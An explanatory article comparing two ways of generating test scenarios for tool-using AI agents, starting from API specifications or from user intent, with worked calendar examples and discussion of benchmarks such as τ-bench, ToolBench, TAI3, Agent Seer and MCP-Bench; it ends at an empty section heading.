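# Building test scenarios for tool-using AI agents from available APIs or from user intent

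## What a test scenario contains and the two places to begin one

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can call software functions as well as write text. If a user wants a meeting moved, a chatbot can explain how to do it, whereas an agent with access to the calendar can move it. In *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identify the environment as the most basic difference between the two. They note that a chatbot only exchanges messages with a person, while an agent acts on websites, programs and databases and has to handle what they return. A grader can judge a chatbot by reading its answer, but has to check what an agent did, because the agent may write a polite confirmation after cancelling the wrong order.

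Developers therefore test agents on scenarios. Each scenario contains a user's request, the starting state of the data, the available tools and a rule for grading the result. Developers often create hundreds of scenarios, and often use a language model to write them. In API-driven generation, the builder starts with the tools and thinks up requests that would need them. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that one program offers to others.) In intent-driven generation, the builder first decides what a user wants and then works out which tools that takes.

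### Tools and their specifications

A model knows a tool only through its specification, a short machine-readable description. Here is one for a tool that moves calendar events:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move an event to a new start time",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id":  { "type": "integer" },
      "new_start": { "type": "string",
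                     "description": "In the calendar's current time zone" }
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

To use the tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each required parameter. The software then runs the function and returns a result or an error. The fields follow *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that defines them. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024 because, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source had needed its own custom connection. Under MCP, a service runs a server that offers tools, and any AI application with an MCP client can request the list of tools and call them.

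The standard has spread widely. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted more than 10,000 active public servers, and the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July 2026. Thousands of services now publish their tools in one format, so a program that turns one service's specifications into test scenarios will run on the others.

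However, a specification does not record who uses the tool, how often or why, and it does not always make clear how tools depend on one another. In the shopping example that accompanies the standard, `add_item` needs a basket identifier that only an earlier call to `create_basket` can supply, so a builder who combines tools at random will produce sequences that cannot run.

### The parts of a scenario

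Many later benchmarks follow the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has two customer-service settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each setting has a database, a set of tools that read or change it, and a written policy that the agent must obey. Each task adds an instruction that the agent never sees. In one, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

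A second language model receives this instruction and plays Mei. This simulated user gives the details as the agent asks for them and cannot see the agent's tool calls. The dialogue differs each time, so it cannot usefully be compared with a model transcript. Yao and colleagues therefore use final-state evaluation. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The reward is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where the first factor is 1 if the two databases are identical and the second is 1 if the agent has told the user everything she needed to know. For Mei, the reference answer consists of one database change (returning the bottle for a refund to her credit card) and two figures, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may look up anything in any order, but it scores zero if it also exchanges the chair.

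Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the shop's policy and still pass, for example by issuing the return without first asking Mei to confirm. The instruction is also hard to write, because it must allow only one correct final database. If it doesn't state which payment method Mei prefers, the simulated user may pick a different one on each run. So the team wrote an instruction, let an agent attempt the task, read the transcript and reworded the instruction until they saw no ambiguity left. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and reviewed those that the agent rarely or never solved.

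The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), relaxes the requirement for a single outcome. In its new telephone-support setting, the grader checks conditions on the final state, such as whether the customer's phone has service. The simulated user also has its own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone, which keep its behaviour closer to the script. *τ²-Bench* reports a simulator error rate of 16% in this setting, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in the older shop setting. Some failures attributed to an agent may therefore be caused by errors in the simulated user.

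Other benchmarks grade the calls themselves. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) generates scenarios in which no tools run. A language model invents the tools' outputs in advance, and the grader compares the agent's calls with an expected list. This allows tests involving software that nobody can safely experiment on, but an agent can lose marks for completing the task with a different valid set of calls.

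### What the user wants

The literature uses "intent" in different senses, so building a scenario from intent requires a definition first. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the content of what a user desires or intends, meaning what the system's work would have to bring about to satisfy the user. Intent is therefore distinct from both the user's sentence and the tool calls that fulfill it. The paper's taxonomy, which was applied to 198 papers on interactive systems for work such as writing, coding and design, distinguishes intents by how specific they are about the means. A distal intent specifies an end state and leaves open how to reach it, while a proximal intent specifies a concrete operation or setting, which largely determines the steps.

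Take a calendar agent with four tools: move an event, find a free slot, share a calendar, set the time zone. Its user lives in New York, and the agent can see the coming week's events. A builder who starts from the tools might pick the first and the last and write:

> Move event 4417 to 10 December at 15:00 and set the time zone to Europe/Paris.

A builder who starts from the user might write:

> I'm in Paris next week, sort out my calls.

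The first request is proximal. It gives a value for every parameter, including an event number that few people would know about their own calendar. The second is distal. The agent has to notice that a call at 16:00 in New York falls at 22:00 in Paris, decide whether that matters, find another slot and move the call. People do make proximal requests ("push my three o'clock to four"), so naming an operation doesn't by itself make a request artificial, but a test that contains only proximal requests is a problem.

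"Sort out my calls" also leaves out many details, and Ram and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a detail may be missing. The user may not care, so any free afternoon slot will do. The user may have a definite preference but not have mentioned it, such as keeping Wednesday's client call where it is. Or the user may not yet have decided whether late calls are acceptable, and will decide only when the agent proposes one. A test builder can handle indifference by accepting several final states, and can put an unstated preference in the simulated user's hidden instruction. An undecided user is much harder to simulate, because an instruction that guarantees one outcome has to fix the user's preference in advance.

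### The two orders as sampling procedures

*ToolSpace* (2026), a method for generating practice environments for agents, describes earlier pipelines as a chain of random draws: a theme, then a database given the theme, then tools given both, then a task given the database and the tools. The same notation makes the present contrast exact. Let $t$ be a set or sequence of tools, $i$ an intent and $q$ the wording of a request. API-driven generation draws

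$$t \sim p_{\text{builder}}(t), \qquad q \sim p_{\text{writer}}(q \mid t),$$

and intent-driven generation draws

$$i \sim p_{\text{users}}(i), \qquad q \sim p_{\text{writer}}(q \mid i), \qquad t \sim p_{\text{solver}}(t \mid i),$$

where the solver is whoever works out which tools the intent takes.

Whether a builder starts with the tool or the user's intent can affect which scenarios result. Any joint distribution over tools $t$ and intents $i$ factors both ways, $p(t)\,p(i \mid t) = p(i)\,p(t \mid i)$, so the order would make no difference if both builders drew from the same joint distribution. To do that, a builder who starts with tools would have to pick each tool as often as users' intents call for it, then pick among the intents behind it in their true proportions. Those numbers make up the usage distribution, which is how often each kind of request occurs when people use the agent,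 and no specification contains them.

Suppose that out of 100 real requests to the calendar agent, each needing one tool, 60 are to move an event, 30 to find a slot, 8 to share the calendar and 2 to set the time zone. If a builder writes the same number of scenarios for each tool, setting the time zone makes up 25% of the test, even though it makes up only 2% of real requests.

A builder who knows the true proportions could correct for that by weighting, but the second draw is harder to correct. A writer given the time-zone tool will write a request to set the time zone, whereas the same writer given a traveller will write a request that requires setting the time zone but doesn't mention it. Some requests can also come from only one of the two starting points. A user who wants the agent to warn everybody about a late arrival needs a messaging tool, which is not among the four, so sampling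 from the tools will never produce that request as something the agent should be able to fulfil. Conversely, a small sample of users may include nobody who wants to share a calendar.

*ToolLoop* (2026), a pipeline for training data, fixes the tool calls first, then derives a request that must imply exactly those calls. "Sort out my calls" would fail this requirement because the number of tool calls it takes depends on what is in the calendar that week.

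A variant of API-driven generation runs the tools before anyone writes a request, so the answer comes from a real run. For example, the free-slot tool might return Thursday at 15:00, and the writer then composes a question with that answer. *DIVE* (2026) calls this execution-first.

### How to classify a benchmark

You can usually tell whether a scenario began from the available APIs or from user intent by asking what the builder fixed first and whether the writer of the request had seen the tool list. The second question is needed because a writer who knows the tools tends to imagine users who need them.

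Builders' labels are a poor guide to where a scenario begins. The "Intent Generation Agent" in *EnterpriseSynth* (Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty, 2026) takes a single API operation and writes requests that the operation would fulfil, so it is API-driven by both questions. The same model then picked the right operation from 15 candidates in 93 to 100% of cases, but the paper cautions that this measures whether the model can recover the operation it wrote the request for. A prompt in *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) looks intent-driven because it calls for a story about the user's goal, a personality and a first message. But it also includes up to 40 randomly chosen tools "for reference" and requires a goal that takes three to five of them.

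Many benchmarks combine the two starting points. For τ-bench, the team designed the tools first, then wrote each user's wishes by hand and derived the reference answer from them. The wishes were written before the tool calls were chosen, but by people who knew every available tool. In the telephone setting of τ²-bench, a program combines small faults into 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues selected 114. Each fault has a function that causes it and a tool call that fixes it. The tasks are thus assembled from tool calls, but each begins with one of three complaints a customer might really have, such as mobile data that does not work.

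Terminology varies from team to team. Karumuri and colleagues use "spec-only" for scenarios made from specifications alone. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes writing the scenario first as the prevailing practice and calls its own reversal of that order "sequence-first". "Task-first" is also in use. Comparison tables seldom show which part of a scenario came first. The one in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) compares twelve benchmarks, including WildToolBench, by number of tools, turns and domains and by whether generation was automatic, but has no column for the starting point.

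### Correct tasks and valid scores

"Validity" has two meanings in this field. Keren and colleagues call a task valid if a program can check success and the reference answer can be reached from the task as written. This is a property of a single scenario, and "task correctness" is a clearer name for it. Keren and colleagues note that reviewers found dozens of faulty tasks in τ-bench, which a corrected edition has since repaired.

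A mistake can easily enter the reference answer, even for the tidy calendar request. Suppose the reference answer makes the two calls in the order the request mentions them. It moves event 4417 to 15:00 while the calendar is still on New York time, then switches to Paris, and the event now sits at 21:00. An agent that sensibly changes the time zone first ends in a different state and fails. Running the reference calls would not expose the mistake, because they execute without error and the goal state is defined as whatever they produce. Checking the reference answer requires a second, independent definition of success. τ²-bench has one in its conditions on the final state. A program creates the fault to be repaired, applies the solution, and confirms that the conditions then hold and did not hold before the last step.

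Score validity is whether the score on a whole set supports the conclusion someone draws from it, such as how well the agent will do with real customers. A hundred flawless variations on "move event 4417" would have perfect task correctness, but a score of 98% on them would be weak evidence of how the agent would do with travellers who want their calls sorted out. The grading rule can also weaken the inference. In one set of Thimmaraju and colleagues' results, accuracy was 48.9% when the grader checked only which operation the model chose, and 21.3% when the arguments also had to be right. The first figure may be a good measure of choosing operations, but a company that read it as the share of jobs done properly would overestimate that share by more than a factor of two.

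## The case for starting from the tools

Intent-driven generation needs evidence about what users want, but a team that has just built a tool has no usage logs to sample. Karumuri and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They think it is worst for new, private or fast-changing APIs, and that it persists in the many in-house tool suites that companies wrap around well-known services. The team does have the tool's specification, which they argue contains enough information for a language model to work out plausible workflows.

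Developers often can't let an agent explore the real system either. Thimmaraju and colleagues point out that internal systems rarely have a realistic sandbox (a copy where mistakes do no harm), that an agent exploring the live system could corrupt data or break compliance rules, and that rate limits cap the number of calls.

Specifications also change faster than people can rewrite tests. Suppose the calendar service adds a required parameter to `move_event` that determines whether the other attendees are notified. Every hand-written reference answer that moves an event is now wrong, and someone has to find and fix each one. A program that generates scenarios from the specification can produce a new set the same day.

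Finally, a list of tools is finite, so a tester can count how many of them the scenarios exercise. There is no complete list of what users might want, and a sample of real requests can easily miss a rare one. If 2% of requests to the calendar agent involve setting the time zone, a sample of 50 has a $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$ chance of containing none. A team may still want to test a tool that people seldom use, such as one that revokes a former employee's access, if it does real damage when it goes wrong.

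### ToolBench and the sampling of APIs

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench, an early and very large example of this approach, from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. They collected 53,190 APIs, dropped the unreliable ones and kept 16,464, which belonged to 3,451 tools. A tool here is a whole service, such as a hotel site, and its APIs are the individual functions. They sampled combinations of APIs and had ChatGPT write requests for them, "instead of brainstorming instructions from scratch".

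For requests that involve one tool, ToolLLM went through the tools in turn. Combining tools was harder because a random draw from the whole marketplace usually gives unrelated tools, so ToolLLM drew two to five tools from the same category or collection on RapidAPI, and at most three APIs from each tool. ChatGPT received the documentation and three sample requests written by experts, and wrote ten new requests at a time. Each request had to use several APIs and supply a value for every required parameter, with ChatGPT making up street names and companies as needed. This produced nearly 200,000 pairs of a request and its relevant APIs, most of which were used to train a model.

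The instructions to ChatGPT include an example in which a user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw it a party, and so asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston, each from a different tool. A language model can find a reason to use almost any set of tools together, which makes the method easy to scale, but it is unlikely that anyone has ever needed this particular set. Researchers later found that some ToolBench requests could not be solved and that others were oddly worded. The methods that followed still started with the tools and then produced the request, but they were designed to select more carefully what to draw from the specification.

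### Sorting parameter values into cases

One way to choose is to look at each tool's parameters. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, which it calls API-driven. The final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *TAI3*, which is now the method's name.

It borrows from ordinary software testing. A tester who cannot try every possible input groups together the inputs that a program should treat alike, and tries one from each group. For a parameter that takes a month as a number, 1 to 12 are valid, while 0 and 13 are invalid. The user of an agent might also say "last month", which depends on context. Feng and colleagues therefore sort the possible values of each parameter into three categories, and each category has its own correct response:

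- If the request is valid, the agent should carry it out.
- If it contains an invalid value, the agent should refuse or warn the user.
- If it leaves out something essential, the agent should ask.

A language model then divides each category into finer classes, such as different date formats. If parameter $p$ has $m(p,c)$ classes in category $c$, the grid for one API has

$$\sum_{p} \sum_{c} m(p,c)$$

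cells, and the model writes one simple request, the seed task, for each cell.

Feng and colleagues' main example is a smart lock with a function called `GrantGuestAccess`, whose parameters are the guests, a start time, an end time and whether access is permanent. A simplified grid for it has 14 classes. They show three failures by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. When a user asked for Tom to have access for an hour from ten the next morning, the agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist. When a user asked for access every week, which the lock does not support, the agent granted permanent access. When a user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving a time, the agent granted it for the whole day without checking. The weekly request is the most worrying, because a guest who should have had a few hours a week could enter at any time.

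Many seed tasks are too easy to reveal such errors, so TAI3 rewords them. A language model proposes variants, and a check by a language model discards any that change what the user wants. To avoid running the agent on every variant, a small model then estimates which ones are hardest to understand. The estimate is

$$\sum_{k} \log P_\theta\!\left(I_k \mid u', I_{<k}\right),$$

where $u'$ is the reworded request, $I_k$ is the $k$-th piece of text in a description of the original intent, and $\theta$ stands for the small model. A low value means that the small model has trouble recovering the intent from the new wording, so TAI3 tries that wording first. It also keeps a memory of tricks that have worked before, sorted by type of parameter. One is to split an amount over two sentences so that the agent has to do a sum; another is to have the user hesitate between two options.

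Feng and colleagues tested the method on 80 APIs with 233 parameters, from finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. The share of cells in which it found at least one error within a fixed number of tries ranged from 45.5% to 85.4% across three agents, five domains and three categories. The method beat a simpler one, in which a model reflects on its earlier attempts and tries again, in all 45 comparisons, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points.

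These percentages show how often at least one of up to five queries made the agent fail, so they are not failure rates for a single query. TAI3 also picks the wordings most likely to cause trouble. An agent that failed on any one wording only 20% of the time, independently of the others, would still fail at least once in five tries in $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$ of cells. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. If a rewording changes what the user wants and the intent checker misses the change, a sensible response will also be counted as a failure.

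The grid is useful even without the rewording, because it reveals gaps in existing tests. Feng and colleagues applied it to Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark with 60 test cases for its `send_email` tool. Despite their number, those cases covered only 4 of the 35 classes: 2 of the 18 valid ones, 1 of the 15 invalid ones and 1 of the 2 underspecified ones. In ToolEmu, the benchmark from which they took their own APIs, they found no cases with invalid values.

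With one seed task per cell, however, the grid covers every class of every parameter but few combinations of classes. A function for paying bills has five parameters with five classes each, so it gets 25 seed tasks, while testing every combination would take $5^5 = 3{,}125$. Coverage also depends on the classes, which a language model chooses under an instruction to avoid creating too many.

More seriously, "invalid" here means invalid for the API. The bill-paying grid lists the date 06/15/2025 as invalid because the function requires 2025-06-15. A user who writes the date with slashes has still made a reasonable request, and a good agent would convert the date and pay the bill. Under the stated rule for invalid values, however, the agent should refuse or warn. The category that looks most like a test of judgement can therefore penalise an agent for helping, unless someone checks what a user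 would mean by the values in each class.

### From a specification to a scenario

TAI3 mostly tests one parameter at a time. Karumuri and colleagues' Agent Seer turns a whole MCP specification into longer scenarios in four stages.

1. A language model receives one tool at a time and describes what the tool does, what it needs, why an agent would call it and which part of a company it might serve.
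2. The model reads all these descriptions and writes scenarios. One prompt requests everyday tasks with few calls, the other "novel, and complex" ones. Each scenario has a request, an ordered list of expected calls with their arguments, and a short reason for each call. The prompt also says that every tool must appear at least once, and if some are still missing, a further prompt lists them by name.
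3. The model invents an output for every call.
4. The model tries to split the scenario into several turns, in which the user reacts to names and numbers from the invented outputs.

The first stage accounts for users by having a model guess how they would use each tool. For `move_event`, it might guess that assistants reschedule meetings when a manager's travel plans change. That guess is reasonable, and most people could check it from their own experience with calendars. Only people who work with an internal purchasing system could check a similar guess about it.

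Karumuri and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the third stage: the model invents the output of each call independently, so an identifier in one may not match the identifier in the next. In the shopping example from the MCP standard, `create_basket` might return basket 81 while the expected call to `add_item` refers to basket 12. If an agent correctly copied 81, its call would not match the reference answer.

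Karumuri and colleagues tried the pipeline on seven public specifications and obtained 337 scenarios. Only 54, nearly all complex, could be split into several turns. Some scenarios count more than once, so the evaluation covers 391 records. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the tool calls from 0 to 1 on whether a tool was necessary, whether the right tools appeared in the right order, and whether the arguments were correct. The mean score was 0.911.

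| Specification | Tools | Mean parameters per tool | Tools used at least once | Tool-calling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator (drawing) | 64 | 3.6 | 56% | 0.898 |
| Selenium (browser automation) | 56 | 1.8 | 100% | 0.935 |
| Redis (data storage) | 47 | 2.1 | 100% | 0.966 |
| Git (version control) | 33 | 11.2 | 100% | 0.857 |
| Elasticsearch (search) | 20 | 1.8 | 100% | 0.930 |
| Slack (messaging) | 16 | 2.2 | 100% | 0.886 |
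| Filesystem (files) | 14 | 1.8 | 100% | 0.876 |

The scenarios used every tool in the six specifications with 14 to 56 tools, but only 36 of the 64 in Illustrator. Illustrator is the only specification with more than 56 tools, so it's impossible to tell whether its size or something else about it caused the drop. The number of parameters seems to matter more for the quality of the calls. Git's tools have by far the most parameters, and Git has the lowest score. One of its parameters, `ref`, appears in seven tools with different meanings, such as where to start a history in one and what to compare against in another.

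The arguments were perfect in only 42% of records. Inaccurate values were by far the most common main problem, affecting 223 records, while the model nearly always got parameter names right. Wrong values matter because the expected calls later become the reference answer. The average score of 0.911 partly hides these errors, since a record with faulty arguments can still get full marks for choosing and ordering its tools. When Karumuri and colleagues counted only the weakest of the four components, the mean fell to 0.781.

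The 0.911 is a grade for the scenarios, not for an agent. One model wrote the scenarios, and a stronger model from the same family judged them. To check whether the shared family had inflated the results, Karumuri and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3.5 judge them again. For tool calls, the mean barely changed, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.79. For coherence, which is roughly whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, Qwen3.5 scored about 0.16 lower, the correlation was only 0.42, and the judges disagreed about which specification had produced the worst conversations. The original coherence score of 0.855 therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge.

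The agreement on tool calls is reassuring as far as it goes. Two models can agree that a call matches a request, though, without knowing whether anyone would make the request. Karumuri and colleagues did no systematic study with human judges and did not compare their scenarios with real requests, although Slack and Git have plenty of users to compare them with. They describe the scores as a proxy that can reveal broad gaps and relative differences, which seems right to me as a description of the method's ambitions, if not yet something the experiment has established. (No agents took the test, so there are no relative differences to check.)

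Using well-known software also makes this an easier version of the cold-start problem. In three scenarios, the model used Git commands that exist in the real program but not in the specification, so it was clearly drawing on its training. It would have no such knowledge of a private purchasing system. That could remove a source of errors, but it could equally make the model much worse at guessing why people use the tools.

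### Following dependencies between tools

Much of what makes agents fail is having to combine several tools, which scenarios written for one tool at a time don't test. *MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from dependency chains, in which the output of one tool supplies the input of the next. It uses 28 MCP servers with a total of 250 tools, covering subjects from medical research to national parks.

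In the first step of their pipeline, OpenAI's o4-mini looks for such chains. Some follow from the tools themselves, as when a search returns an identifier that another tool needs to fetch a document. Others come from the task scenario, as when one tool's result determines which tool to use next, or when two sources must be checked against each other. The model then writes a task around the chain. The prompt specifies "MAXIMUM complexity" and requires concrete values throughout, so that the agent never has to ask for more information.

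Next, the model rates each task for solvability and usefulness on a scale of 1 to 10. A task needs at least 9 for solvability but only 5 for usefulness, so it can pass even if the model rates it as having "Limited practical value, mostly academic exercise", the description for scores of 4 to 5. The filter is stricter about solvability than usefulness, which is understandable in a benchmark whose tasks must at least be possible.

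The model also rewrites the task as a vaguer, more conversational request, without tool names or a list of steps. For example, a formal instruction to analyse the finances of three technology companies becomes a worry about whether to rebalance a portfolio. The rewritten request keeps the values that the calculation needs. People then check that the tasks are realistic and can be carried out. The final set has 104 tasks, of which 56 use one server, 30 use two and 18 use three. Each task also comes with ten irrelevant servers, which add more than 100 tools that the agent has to ignore.

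This improves on ToolBench's cat party. In one task, somebody planning three days of camping in Yosemite wants an open campground with showers and no alerts, the driving time from San Jose, the opening hours of the nearest visitor centre, a weather forecast and a shop within about five kilometres. People do plan trips like this, and later steps need information from earlier ones, since the agent has to choose a campground before it can look up its elevation.

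However, the rewriting changes only the wording. In the notation of the previous section, it draws a new $q$ while the tools $t$ stay fixed. The camper's requests about the campground's elevation, the visitor centre, the alerts and the nearby shop each match a tool on the list. A camper who had never seen the list might have asked whether dogs are allowed, or just for somewhere quiet. Hiding the tools' names is a useful test of whether the agent can find them, but the requests are still based on the list.

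A language model grades the agent's work using both the vague request and the original detailed task, which the agent never saw. Under the grading instructions, the agent may understand the vague request differently and still be right, but the grader must judge task completion against the detailed version. An agent that reads the request in a sensible but different way may therefore lose marks for failing to meet requirements it was never given.

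The results show why chains are worth the effort. Among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, even fairly small ones usually wrote calls in the correct format, and most of the strong ones did so more than 98% of the time. The models differed much more in planning. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 0.749, and needed nearly 79 calls per task on average. The largest group of its planning failures on single-server tasks (25.8%) involved steps in the wrong order or missed dependencies. A test of isolated calls would not have distinguished well between even these models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

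MCP-Bench's method could generate new scenarios whenever tools change, but Wang and colleagues fix each server at one version so that results remain comparable over time. This is sensible for a public ranking, and a company could still run the same pipeline on its own servers after every update. The literature mostly lacks studies in which a team regenerates its scenarios after a real change and shows that the new set catches faults the old one missed. Feng and colleagues come closest by showing that some rewording tricks learned in one domain carry over to another, but this concerns new tools more than new versions of old ones.

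### What full coverage amounts to

The strongest argument for starting from the tools is that it lets a tester measure coverage, but a figure of 100% needs a closer look. Thimmaraju and colleagues built EnterpriseSynth, a pipeline that turns specifications into training and test data. They took five operations from each of three large services, GitHub, Stripe and Slack, and had a model write three requests for each operation. Coverage was 100% because each of the 15 selected operations received a request, and diversity was 100% because all 45 requests were different.

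Thimmaraju and colleagues caution that the diversity figure rules out only exact repetition. "Move my three o'clock to four" and "Move my three o'clock to five" would count as fully diverse. They found it more informative to read the requests, some of which described distinct business situations, such as rotating access to a password-like secret or limiting it to certain projects. The 100% coverage figure refers only to the 15 operations the team sampled, out of the 1,465 that the three services offer.

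Even the total can be hard to establish. The first version of their parser found 67 required parameters in GitHub's specification, so a test that covered all 67 would have looked complete. But the parser had skipped parameters that the specification defines once and refers to from many places. After the team corrected this, the count rose to 1,721.

Papers also define coverage differently. Agent Seer counts a tool as covered once it appears in a single scenario, whatever its arguments, while TAI3 requires a separate task for each class of values. Neither counts sequences of tools, which Keren and colleagues' TASTE sets out to cover. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only with the list it refers to and the rule for counting an item as covered. With both, it can identify the tools that nobody has tested, which a sample of user requests cannot do on its own.

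Thimmaraju and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a true cold-start experiment. They wrote five unpublished specifications, for systems such as staff records and purchasing, so that no model could know them from training. They then fine-tuned a very small model on 45 generated examples from the three public services. Its accuracy in choosing operations rose from 23.3% to 40.0% on the private specifications, and from 18.8% to 39.6% on public ones it had not seen. So training on generated data can help a model choose operations in unfamiliar tools. The private estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 test items. The same pipeline generated those items, so the experiment does not show that they resemble what staff would ask.

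### Requests that no tool can fulfil

An objection to starting from the tools is that sampling from them never produces requests they can't fulfil, such as the earlier one to warn everybody about a late arrival. An agent that receives such a request has to recognise that it can't help, and perhaps suggest something else, instead of calling the function that fits most closely.

The objection applies to most of the methods above because of how they build scenarios. Qin and colleagues discard any request said to need APIs that were not in the sample. Karumuri and colleagues instruct their model to use the tools available, and Wang and colleagues reject tasks that score too low on solvability. An agent that never says it can't complete a task could do very well on such scenarios.

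TAI3 is a partial exception. In its smart lock example, the user asks for weekly access, which real users would want but the tool cannot provide. The agent instead gives the guest permanent access, an error that a test should catch. The full grid for `GrantGuestAccess` has nine invalid classes and six valid ones, so Feng and colleagues can fairly say that starting from the API does not confine them to requests it supports.

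But these requests are all close to something the API supports. The model generates a request for weekly access because the function has a start time and an end time, and a repeating period is a natural way to go beyond them. A homeowner might also want the porch light to come on when Tom arrives, but that request doesn't correspond to any parameter of `GrantGuestAccess`, valid or invalid, so going through the parameters more thoroughly would not produce it.

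A builder could widen the range of tests a little by removing a tool from the list but keeping the requests written for it. If the calendar agent loses the tool for sharing calendars, every request to share one tests whether the agent admits that it can't. This takes almost no extra work, and the correct response is clear. The requests would still come only from tools that somebody had already thought to build, so the builder would have to ask people what else they want from a calendar or watch what they do.

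## The case for starting from what users want

Supporters of intent-driven generation argue that tests should reflect what an agent is for. A company deploys a calendar agent to help people organize their calendars, and tests it to predict how well it will do that. People don't group their goals by tool, so the tests must sample the goals themselves.

It also has to sample the way people talk, which a set of complete, self-contained requests would not capture. The traveller who says "I'm in Paris next week, sort out my calls" might go on with "and Thursday?", then ask whether it will rain, then decide that Wednesday's client call should stay where it was. The second message can't be understood without the first, the question about rain involves none of the four calendar tools, and the last message undoes part of the work.

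Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Planning, Creation, Usage*, describe the natural order of work as a request, then a plan, then the choice or creation of tools. They argue that the available tools should constrain neither the request nor the plan. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, argue that simple but realistic user behaviour challenges agents more than artificially complex tasks do. On that view, a prompt that demands maximum complexity, like the one behind MCP-Bench, gives a test the wrong kind of difficulty. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also lists false confidence as a drawback of automated tests that do not match real usage.

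### What a weak task gives away

A second guide, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, compares strong test tasks with weaker ones. One strong task is to schedule a meeting with Jane next week about the latest Acme Corp project, attach the notes from the last planning meeting and book a room. The weaker version is "Schedule a meeting with jane@acme.corp next week." It includes Jane's address, so the agent can copy it into the call without having to work out who Jane is.

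In another strong task, a customer reports three charges for one purchase attempt, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and work out whether the same thing happened to other customers. The weaker version is "Search the payment logs for purchase_complete and customer_id=9182." Whoever wrote that had already decided where to look, which event to look for and which field to filter by, so the agent only has to copy those decisions into a tool call.

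The weaker tasks are weak because their writer has already turned the user's problem into tool calls, which is work the user wanted the agent to do. Including the customer number doesn't weaken them, since the strong version includes it too.

Strong tasks are harder to grade. In the strong task of a third pair, the agent has to prepare an offer that might persuade a departing customer to stay, and there is no exact answer to which offer would be most compelling. Anthropic wants every task to have a verifiable outcome, but accepts a language model as the judge where comparing text would be too strict. The guide also allows more ways of writing tasks than its examples suggest. It recommends letting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, explore the tools and draft dozens of tasks with answers, provided that real uses inspire them.

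Tasks that begin with a purpose are also easier to reuse when the tools change. Anthropic advises developers to merge low-level tools into ones that do a whole job, such as a single `schedule_event` in place of `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event`. After that merge, a reference answer made of calls to the three old tools is useless. The request to meet Jane still makes sense, and its answer stays valid if the grader checks only that the meeting exists, with the notes attached and a room booked. A test regenerated from the new specification won't show whether the redesign helped, because the agent will have taken different tests before and after it.

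### Early attempts to ask people first

User research can shape a benchmark without supplying any of its requests. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 500 people who were interested in adding tools to language models, and found that users' needs differed in two ways. Some users have two or three APIs, while others have hundreds, too many for a model of that time to read at once. Some break a job into steps themselves, while others state the whole job and expect the model to do the rest. From these differences, they derived three abilities to test: calling a known API, finding one and calling it, and planning a series of calls to APIs that the model first has to find.

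However, they started from the tools when they wrote the dialogues. For the first ability, they drew APIs at random from a pool of 73 and asked annotators to imagine a request that those APIs could resolve. For the other two, annotators looked at sets of one to five APIs and judged whether each set could meet some complex need. So although the interviews determined which abilities the test covers, its users' requests came from the APIs. As far as the paper explains, the interviews didn't determine the mix of dialogues either. Of the 314 dialogues, 214 test the first ability and 50 test each of the others.

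UltraTool, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, comes much closer to starting from the user. Experts in more than 20 fields, such as flights, hotels and alarms, wrote complex requests. GPT-4 broadened them and made them harder, and reviewers removed any that didn't match real needs. GPT-4 then wrote a plan for each request without a fixed tool list, invented any tools still missing, and filled in the calls. After six experts corrected the results, the set held 5,824 examples and 2,032 tools. The requests weren't fully independent of tools, because the experts who wrote them also had to suggest several tools for each one.

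This order lets UltraTool test whether a model can recognize when it lacks a tool, which most tool-first methods leave out. In one exercise, the model receives a plan and eight tools and has to mark any steps that none of the tools can handle. A calendar user's request to warn everybody about a late arrival would fit this test.

The drawback is that none of the tools work. Huang and colleagues call them skeletons because each has a name, a description and parameters, but no program behind it. Agents can't run them, so there is no final state to inspect. Instead, a program compares the model's answers with the reference step by step, or a language model scores them from 1 to 10. A plan can therefore look sensible and earn a high score even if it would fail at the first unexpected result.

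### Where intents come from and what they cost

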